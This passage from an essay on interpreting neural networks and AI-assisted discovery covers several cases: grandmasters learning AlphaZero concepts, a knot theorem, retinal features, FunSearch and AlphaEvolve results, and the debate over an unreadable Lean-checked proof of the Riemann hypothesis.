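The network also has to get from *a* and *b* to the angle for their sum. It stores a sine and a cosine for each input number and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

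cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

There is a matching rule for the sine.

The network's accuracy on new pairs shows that its answers are reliable. By reading the network, we also learn its method, which could be used with another prime in place of 113, and why the highest score has to belong to the right answer. We learn hardly anything about addition itself, because mathematicians already knew all the mathematics in the method. The researchers used that knowledge to recognise what the network was doing, an advantage the people without Newton would not have.

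### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already know. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

When AlphaZero looks at a position, each of its neurons takes on a value. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in the space of these values, which means a list of weights *v* whose weighted sum with the neurons' values is high when the concept is present. To find such a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had also examined. They looked for a *v* that uses as few neurons as possible and satisfies

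*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line)

at every step, where *z* stands for the neurons' values. The idea is that AlphaZero prefers a line because there is more of something good in it. For concepts that help AlphaZero avoid something bad, they reversed the inequality.

To find advanced concepts, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, the stronger of which would be expected to score about 68% against the other. They then filtered the results in two ways:

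- *Can another system learn it?* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Is it new?* They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

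Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, four per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
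| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each person had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so this comes to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed, so in one continuation White can give up the queen and still stand better. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice leaves White lost. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

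This is some evidence that people can learn concepts from a network, but it is weaker than it looks. Each player answered only a few puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions, so we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers did make that comparison when they taught the concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much faster from positions that showed the concept than from random ones.

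The researchers also taught the grandmasters each concept only through examples, without describing it in words, and relied on them to see what the examples had in common. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed some of the finer points behind it, and then gave the wrong answer to a later puzzle on the same concept. So at best the study taught the grandmasters a method, which the researchers could only partly explain by linking each concept to familiar ones such as space or king safety.

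### From three measurements of a knot to a theorem

Mathematicians got further with the network that predicts a knot's signature from its geometry, because they could turn what they found into a theorem. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) reports that the three inputs that most affected the network's predictions all describe the shape of the space close to the knot.

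They checked this by training a new network on those three inputs alone, and it did as well as the original. The natural slope is a single number that combines the three. To define it, mathematicians consider a path that starts on a small loop around the knotted string and leaves the loop at right angles, running as straight as possible along the surface around the string. The path eventually returns to the loop, having gone once along the string and some number of times around it. That number, which need not be whole, is the slope. A simple model that fitted a straight line to the slope matched the network's 78%, so the slope contained everything the network had been using, and the network was no longer needed.

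The mathematicians' first conjecture was that for every hyperbolic knot

|2 × signature − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂

with *c*₁ and *c*₂ fixed. It agreed with several large collections of knots, but it was false. They found the counterexamples by building knots of a special braided form, unlike the ones that had suggested the conjecture. To repair it they brought in the injectivity radius, which was also among the inputs that mattered most to the network, and they were able to prove the corrected version.

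A second project in the same study dealt with *Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, which mathematicians calculate from pairs of rearrangements of a list. A 40-year-old conjecture implies that they can also be calculated from certain large networks of points and lines, called graphs, without the labels that say what each line stands for. A neural network learned to do this fairly accurately. When the mathematicians examined which parts of the graphs mattered most, lines of one type turned up more often than they expected. This led them to split each graph into two simpler pieces and prove a formula that gives the polynomial from the pieces. Finding the right split still required the labels, so the formula did not settle the conjecture. But every other split they tried, in about three million cases, also gave the right answer, and they conjectured that this always happens.

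Davies and colleagues point out that their approach needs a domain where researchers can generate very many examples, and where the pattern already appears in examples small enough to calculate. Mathematics also allows proofs, unlike medicine.

### What a photograph of the eye reveals

Doctors can't tell whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but networks can. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes one such network, trained on 84,743 photographs. Its score of 0.93 means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 93% of the time.

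In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find the difference between male and female eyes. They trained their own network on far fewer photographs, and it scored 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another. Their saliency maps highlighted mainly the blood vessels and the *optic disc*, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. They also used a program to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more sharply outlined disc.

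Delavari and colleagues did not take these pictures as an accurate account of the network. They used them to write down 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, such as that male eyes have more branches in their blood vessels. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine passed. They then tested the nine on another 400, and five passed again. Here are those five and two of the failures, with the difference between the sexes in standard deviations:

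| Measurement | In 100 photographs | In 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points and ends | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of vessels in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
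| Size of the vessel-free zone in the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

All the differences shrank in the larger test, as one would expect when researchers pick out the biggest differences in a small sample, since some of them are big by chance. Without the second test, the researchers would have reported at least four differences that they could not confirm. The confirmed differences are small. With a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, a randomly chosen male eye has a higher value than a randomly chosen female eye only about 58% of the time.

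The researchers then gave 26 ophthalmologists a lesson of about 15 minutes on the new features. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists picked the male eye from a pair of one male and one female eye 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards they picked it 65.9% of the time, roughly as good as the network. A group of 31 people with no medical experience of such photographs did just as well. But the lesson included 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each, and no group did the practice without also being given the description of the features, so some of the improvement may have come from things people noticed for themselves.

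The gap between 66% and 93% also suggests that better networks use a lot of information that nobody has identified yet. For example, the more accurate network did worse on eyes with disease in the *fovea*, the centre of sharp vision, so it may rely on something there. The only difference the table lists near the fovea is in the vessel-free zone, and that difference disappeared in the second test.

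A patient's sex is already in the medical record, so the researchers chose it only to try out the method. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later studied whether an eye disease caused by diabetes looks different in men and women (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, 2025). They matched the two groups for age, ethnicity and disease severity so that the network could not rely on differences in those.

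### Caffeine and tumours

In *Put it to the Test* (2025), the philosopher Florian Boge and the bioinformatician Axel Mosig argue that explanations of a model can help explain the world if researchers turn them into testable claims. They give two examples from biology, only one of which taught biologists something new.

The less successful example is a network that recognises tumours of a certain genetic type from images of tissue. Its heatmaps highlighted mucus-filled regions, which researchers already knew to be linked to that type of tumour. The heatmaps were consistent with the known mechanism but did not test it or add anything to it, and researchers could interpret them only because they already knew the mechanism.

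The better example comes from drug research. Some molecules act on one protein in the body and others on two, and chemists want to know why. In a 2021 study, Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, to tell the two kinds apart. They calculated how much each part of a molecule contributed to the prediction by comparing predictions with and without that part, across many combinations of the other parts. For one pair of proteins, the parts with the largest contributions often formed a caffeine structure. Few one-protein molecules contained caffeine, and the models misclassified almost all of them as acting on two proteins, which is further evidence that the models relied on caffeine.

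This suggested that molecules of this kind act on both proteins because they contain caffeine. The researchers searched the literature and found an earlier laboratory study in which different molecules built around caffeine also acted on both. The models had not been trained on these molecules, so the agreement is evidence about the chemistry as well as the models. But it does not prove that the caffeine part causes the effect. Boge and Mosig suggest that chemists could test this further by altering that part and checking whether the molecule still acts on both proteins.

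### A reliable model and a faithful explanation

Researchers in all these cases needed evidence from outside the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this will always be so, however good the models and the tools for reading them become. Like Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty, their argument is about the connection between a model and the world, but they ask what happens after someone has explained the model. A *faithful explanation* is one that correctly reports what a trained system does. Their argument goes like this:

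1. To check that a model is reliable, we compare its predictions with what happens.
2. To check that an explanation is faithful, we compare it with the model.
3. A claim about the structure of the world says which causes or mechanisms produce what happens.
4. Neither check compares anything with those causes or mechanisms.
5. So a model and its explanation can pass both checks perfectly even if the world works differently from the model.
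6. So passing both checks doesn't justify a claim about the structure of the world.

Oh and Jin defend the crucial fifth step with three cases. In the first, networks learned to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers radiographers put on an image to show left and right. When researchers swapped the markers between images, the predictions changed a lot, so the maps were faithful to what the networks used. The markers had been useful only because the images of sick and healthy patients came from different places. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

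More testing exposed that mistake, but it can't catch all of them. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones during X-rays in every hospital that researchers can reach. A network that detects posture and a network that detects disease would then make the same predictions, so no test on ordinary images could tell them apart. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but there are none in this scenario. Researchers would have to create the case on purpose, for example by X-raying everyone in the same position, and they would think to do that only if they already suspected that posture matters.

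In the last case, the model is right about everything. Oh and Jin argue that two such models could still work differently inside, and that at most one of them would work as the world does. Modular addition is a real example. Later researchers found that networks with slightly different designs learn a different procedure from the one Nanda and colleagues found, and get the same answers. A perfectly faithful account of either network describes how that network adds, but neither procedure is *the* way that addition works.

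One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that it has to share the structure of the world. Lemos and colleagues did something like this when they built Newton's laws of motion into a network and then recovered his law of gravitation from it. Oh and Jin answer that the knowledge then comes from the people who built it in. This is true of the laws of motion, but Lemos and colleagues did not build in how gravity depends on mass and distance. They found that in the trained network.

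I would conclude, more narrowly than Oh and Jin, that reliability on *ordinary* data is never enough. Newton couldn't observe gravity directly either, only how bodies fall and orbit. If a model also correctly predicted what would happen under every deliberate change, it would be right about which of its inputs make a difference and could be wrong only about the steps in between. Oh and Jin count such experiments as evidence from outside. Whatever we call them, researchers need to look for cases where rival explanations disagree, and more data of the same kind may contain none.

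### What the attempts support

Oh and Jin distinguish a strong and a weak use of an explained model. In the strong use, researchers take the explanation to show how the world works. In the weak use, it gives them a possibility worth testing, or a better grasp of which things are correlated. Oh and Jin reject the strong use and accept the weak one, provided the possibility fits what people already know or can be tested.

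The knot result supports them. The false conjecture agreed with large amounts of data, and it came from a network that predicted well and from measurements that did matter to the network's predictions. The network only helped the mathematicians decide where to look. They learned from specially built knots that the conjecture was false, and from a proof that the corrected version holds for all hyperbolic knots.

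The retina study also fits the weak reading, and it suggests that an explanation of a network can be useful without being faithful. Nobody checked whether the network counted vessel branches. The difference in branches is real either way, because the researchers measured it in new photographs, but they still don't know why male eyes have more.

The chess study marked the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves, so their scores show that they came to play more like AlphaZero. AlphaZero's reliability is enough to support the claim that these moves are good, and Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify a prediction. It is not enough to show that the bishop move is good *because* it lures the pawn forward, but anyone can easily test that explanation by setting up the same position with the pawn on its original square and seeing that the sacrifice fails. Players can run this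 kind of experiment, which doctors often can't, because the rules of chess are fully known.

### How readable networks are in late 2026

These studies mostly showed which inputs or directions mattered, which is far less than Nanda and colleagues' complete reading of their small network. Olah hoped that large networks could also be read completely, as computer code that people could follow, though it might be as long as an operating system.

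In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers largely misread neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. For years these neurons seemed to be the main obstacle to reading a network. Researchers concluded that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same ones, and that people have to untangle the concepts before they can read anything. One neuron in an early image network, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but it seems to respond to a V shape they share. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of that network. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. In one open language model, about 90% of neurons seem to have one main job, if one counts their positive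 and negative responses separately.

Other work supports part of this. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that only a few neurons matter at a time. In the model tested, keeping just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

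But a larger model may take longer to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each *token* (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons.

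Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings (cited in Newsroom America's 2026 news report on Cammarata's essay). This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how the network uses it. Someone could label every neuron in a chess network, as "trapped bishop" or "open column" for example, and still not know how the network weighs these features against each other to choose a move.

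Neurons are also easier to label when they represent concepts people already have. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, which they could label because they already knew about both. Olah expected networks to become easier to read as they approached human ability, then harder beyond it, as their concepts stayed crisp but became alien to people. A neuron that tracked something nobody had named would be much harder to label, even if it responded to nothing else. Researchers would have to look at many examples and work out what they had in common, as the grandmasters had to do with AlphaZero's puzzles.

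## Algorithms and proofs found by AI: readable results and unreadable ones

A large language model's weights are as opaque as AlphaZero's, but the model can write a ten-line program or a one-page proof that people can read. The search behind that result is still opaque, because nobody knows why the model tried one idea and not another. But someone who can check a proof line by line doesn't need to know how the search went, just as chemists, in Duede's account of discovery, did not need to trust Kekulé's daydream. AI systems also produce results that computers can check but people cannot follow.

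### Reading FunSearch's programs

In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. Mathematicians call such a collection a *cap set* and want to know how large it can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and until 2023 the largest known cap set had 496 of them.

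FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, found a collection of 512 cards that contains no set. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes the method. A language model writes a short program that gives each card a priority. Another program takes the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a set. The size of the final collection is the score. FunSearch then gives the model some of the best programs so far, prompts it for a better one, and repeats this a very large number of times.

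The output is a program, not just a list of 512 cards, so the researchers could look for ideas in it. This worked best with *admissible sets*, related objects that mathematicians use to build very large cap sets. One program built an admissible set with 12 positions and an unexpected symmetry. The positions fell into four groups of three, and rotating the positions within any group left the set unchanged. The researchers then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so FunSearch could handle 24 positions. The largest cap set grows roughly like *c*ⁿ as the number of features *n* increases. Mathematicians had proved that *c* is at least 2.2180, and the new sets raised this lower bound to 2.2202.

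So people learned a method as well as some answers, but not why good admissible sets have this symmetry or whether 512 is the maximum for eight features.

Another FunSearch program packs items into bins as they arrive. A common rule is to put each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch's program does this only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise usually chooses a roomier bin. The researchers got a usable rule from the code and could see why it helps. The common rule might put a 27-unit item into a bin with 30 units of space left, leaving a gap of 3 that probably nothing will ever fill.

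### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, found a faster way to multiply certain grids of numbers, called matrices. A smaller example shows what such a method looks like. To multiply *a* + *bi* by *c* + *di*, where *i*² = −1, the usual method takes four multiplications and gives

(*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*

But three multiplications are enough: *ac*, *bd* and (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*). Subtracting the first two products from the last leaves *ad* + *bc*. For 2 + 3*i* and 4 + 5*i*, the three products are 8, 15 and 45, so the answer is (8 − 15) + (45 − 8 − 15)*i*, or −7 + 22*i*.

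In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick that multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so using the trick at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the kind in the example above.

Anyone can check the new method by multiplying everything out, as with the three products. But in the small example, one line of algebra also shows why the trick works. With 48 products, a reader can confirm that all the unwanted terms cancel without finding a short reason why. AlphaEvolve found the method by improving a program that searches for such methods numerically. Reading that program shows how to search for a 48-product method but doesn't explain why one exists.

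The result mainly showed that fewer than 49 multiplications are enough for complex numbers, which had been an open question for 56 years. It is still unclear whether 47 are enough. The method also gave mathematicians something to build on, and within weeks Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) had transformed it into a version that does not need complex numbers.

If one applies the method repeatedly to larger and larger *n* by *n* matrices, the work grows like *n* to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's. Mathematicians already had impractical methods with lower exponents. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof does not determine the minimum number of multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices.

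### Five proofs from late 2026

AI-assisted proofs differ much more in readability than these programs do. The least readable proof settles the most famous question. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. A smooth formula predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and similar limits apply however far one counts. The hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the *zeta function*, which encodes the primes. Under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line with real part 1/2.

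On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It came as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There was no paper. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), released the same day, ranked this proof and two others by how "digested" they were. The other two show that the equations for fluid flow can *blow up*, meaning that a smooth flow can develop an infinity in a finite time.

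In early December Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture. An *operator* moves the points of a space around while respecting addition and scaling. Some operators keep a smaller part of the space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space keeps every point of its axis on the axis. With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, every operator does this. The counterexample is an operator that keeps no such part of its infinite-dimensional space within itself. It takes up five pages, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026).

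The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. An AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

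| Theorem | What appeared | How far people could follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A proof and a Lean check | Experts understood it |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | A five-page paper and a Lean version | Anthropic's researchers read it and confirmed it |
| Blow-up for fluids without friction | A readable paper and a Lean version | Readers could follow the argument |
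| Blow-up for fluids with friction | A rough paper and a Lean version | The strategy was clear, but the paper needed rewriting |
| Riemann hypothesis | A four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean | Nobody could explain it from end to end |

An opaque search can therefore produce either a readable result or an unreadable one. Readability depends partly on the theorem, since one well-chosen operator is enough for a counterexample, while the Riemann proof draws on much of modern number theory. It also depends on how much work people put into the writing. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the unpublished written version is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages but later called that figure a joke. Alpöge also expected most of the text to turn out to be unnecessary.

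### What a computer check settles

Lean has a small core program, the *kernel*, that tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however anyone found the proof. To rely on this, people need to answer four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

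- Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse, because Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong statement. The code can also leave out the paper's main result, as it does for about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026.

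A check can also fail because the checker has a bug. In July 2026 a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of an independent kernel. (The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number with three times itself plus one, you always reach 1.) *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the supposed disproof exploited a different bug in each program. The developers fixed Lean's bug within days. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that has been proved unable to accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

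The Riemann proof passed all these tests. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

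None of this explains why the theorem is true. A computer can prove that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. Someone who instead pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gets 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Lean would accept either proof, but the second also shows why the total is 5,050 and gives a method for the numbers up to 1,000.

Even if a readable paper comes with the code, the written argument may not be the one the computer checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result on fluid blow-up did not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still correct in such a case, but anyone who relies on the paper for an explanation is trusting an argument that no computer has checked.

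### De Toffoli and Duede on answers and solutions

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that an unreadable proof does not really solve a problem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine could check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to one another and use for further work. The argument goes roughly like this:

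1. Mathematicians want a proof to give them certainty and to show them what makes the theorem true.
2. A formal proof gives certainty, but people may not be able to find the ideas in it.
3. In the past nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping some of its main ideas, so the two kinds of proof usually came together. With AI they can come apart.
4. A real solution has to be both logical and intelligible.
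5. So a formal proof that nobody can follow provides an answer but not a solution.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that proofs must be shareable. They argue that a proof is special because people can, in principle, go through it themselves and need not take anyone's word for the result.

The first premise comes from a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, which *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) quotes at length. Thurston thought that mathematicians' real product is human understanding. His main example was the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that every map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer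 to show that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, because replacing the arrangement would always give a smaller map that also needs five. There is therefore no smallest map that needs five colours, and so no such map at all.

The computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was controversial. Thurston attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" rather than to doubt about the result.

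The four colour theorem supports the first premise but complicates the third. Appel and Haken understood their strategy, which fits in a paragraph, but nobody could take in all the cases. So half a century ago people already had a logical proof that was only partly intelligible, since they understood it in outline but not in detail. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case of the same thing, since Alpöge also understood parts of the strategy.

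The point about shareability is true but also applies to much human mathematics. Someone who runs Lean on the Riemann proof does not have to believe Alpöge but does have to trust the software and hardware. Mathematicians who use a theorem from another field usually trust colleagues in the same way, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Checking a proof with several independent kernels is probably at least as good a reason to believe the theorem as approval by a few tired referees, but it does not help anyone understand why the theorem holds.

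The fourth premise depends on what counts as a solution. De Toffoli and Duede compare the bare answer to the blow-up problem with the "42" that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything. They grant that OpenAI supplied much more than a "yes". A formal proof contains every step, so people can search it for the reason, which they could not do with "42". A Lean proof is also easier to study than a network's weights, because every line of Lean already has a definite mathematical meaning. Researchers who read the network for modular addition had to work out what its numbers stood for.

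A bare answer can also be very valuable. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. The proof made them all unconditional at once, without anyone having to understand it first. For Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the value of mathematics lies in its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a formal proof provides both.

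As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof also shows that such a problem can be solved without a new type of mathematics. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026 Tao expected a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The code may well contain such a connection, and Pagel thinks it almost certainly contains either one or a new technique, but nobody knows where.

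Perhaps the most defensible position is the one in Idrissi's *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). Idrissi, a mathematician, thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof is not illuminating, but would not consider the work finished until people understood why the statement is true. This position keeps the substance of De Toffoli and Duede's argument without their definition of a solution.

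Readability alone does not make a proof reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models had pointed out problems in it within about eight hours. De Toffoli and Duede make the same point with Thurston's work. He once announced a major theorem with incomplete proofs, and critics complained that a great insight announced this way could hold up other mathematicians, who could neither rely on it nor get credit for completing it.

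### Whether it matters who finds the proof

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász responds to colleagues who want to keep AI away from certain problems. Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who also worked on the knot theorem that began with a network's predictions, argues that research should enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discovery. If AI could find a cure for cancer in a few weeks, he argues, nobody would accept that researchers should refuse its help because they learn so much from running experiments themselves. So either the problems mathematicians study do not matter to the public, or excluding AI from them goes against the public good.

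This is a convincing argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that an unreadable proof is enough. Juhász says that when a model produces a checkable and readable proof, others can study it, but the Riemann proof was checkable and not readable. The analogy with medicine also fails here, because a drug can cure patients even if nobody knows how it works, whereas much of the public value of a proof in pure mathematics comes from using its ideas elsewhere.

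In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026) wrote that the blow-up problem matters little for practical work with fluids, because engineers and weather forecasters already know what their simulations can do. He saw its value mostly in the advances it could lead to, and feared that an AI-generated solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of them. Juhász answers that most solved problems open the way to deeper questions.

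A few days later, Tao had a more encouraging example. Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster had proved, with a lot of AI input, that fluids can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on them. Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao by telephone, and Tao (2026) could then summarise the strategy in a few sentences. The proof starts with a flow and adds a small, localised ripple on a much finer scale. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and by then the next, even finer ripple is ready to grow. This is the kind of explanation De Toffoli and Duede want, but the two experts had spent weeks rewriting the arguments to reach it, even though they already understood the approach, which other mathematicians had developed earlier.

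### Making a proof shorter and making it clearer

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests rewriting unreadable proofs the way programmers reorganise badly written code without changing what it does. Some logically equivalent versions of a proof will be easier to follow than the one the AI found. One obvious measure of readability is the proof's length when it can cite a shared library of definitions and theorems. Turning a 1,000-line argument into a general lemma and citing it 50 times takes about 1,050 lines, compared with 50,000 for repeating the argument each time.

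The Riemann proof provided a quick test of this idea. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers first deleted code that the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, many of which Lean's library did not have. But even if all those tools moved into the library, the proof would still be more than a million lines long.

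On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic published a complete rewrite, produced with Claude, in two editions of about 76,000 and 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter edition proves the same theorems and passed all the checks. So Letovsky was right that a much shorter equivalent proof could exist. But Sernau's team meant people to read the longer edition, which has a clearer structure and plenty of documentation. Length is therefore at best a rough measure of how hard a proof is to understand, and Letovsky allows that there may be other measures.

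Some proofs remain too long for people to check by hand. In 1996 four mathematicians cut the number of arrangements in the four colour proof to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them, and nobody has found a proof that works without a computer.

A new definition often does the most to shorten a proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he considers one of his best. Its proof takes only a few pages once the right concepts are in place, and the hard part was coming up with them. An AI system that proves a theorem without such concepts may leave out what people would have found most useful. Someone then has to find them, and mathematicians have tended to reward that work less than proving theorems. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", similar to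 the credit people used to get for solving an open problem.

### Turning the Riemann proof into an explanation

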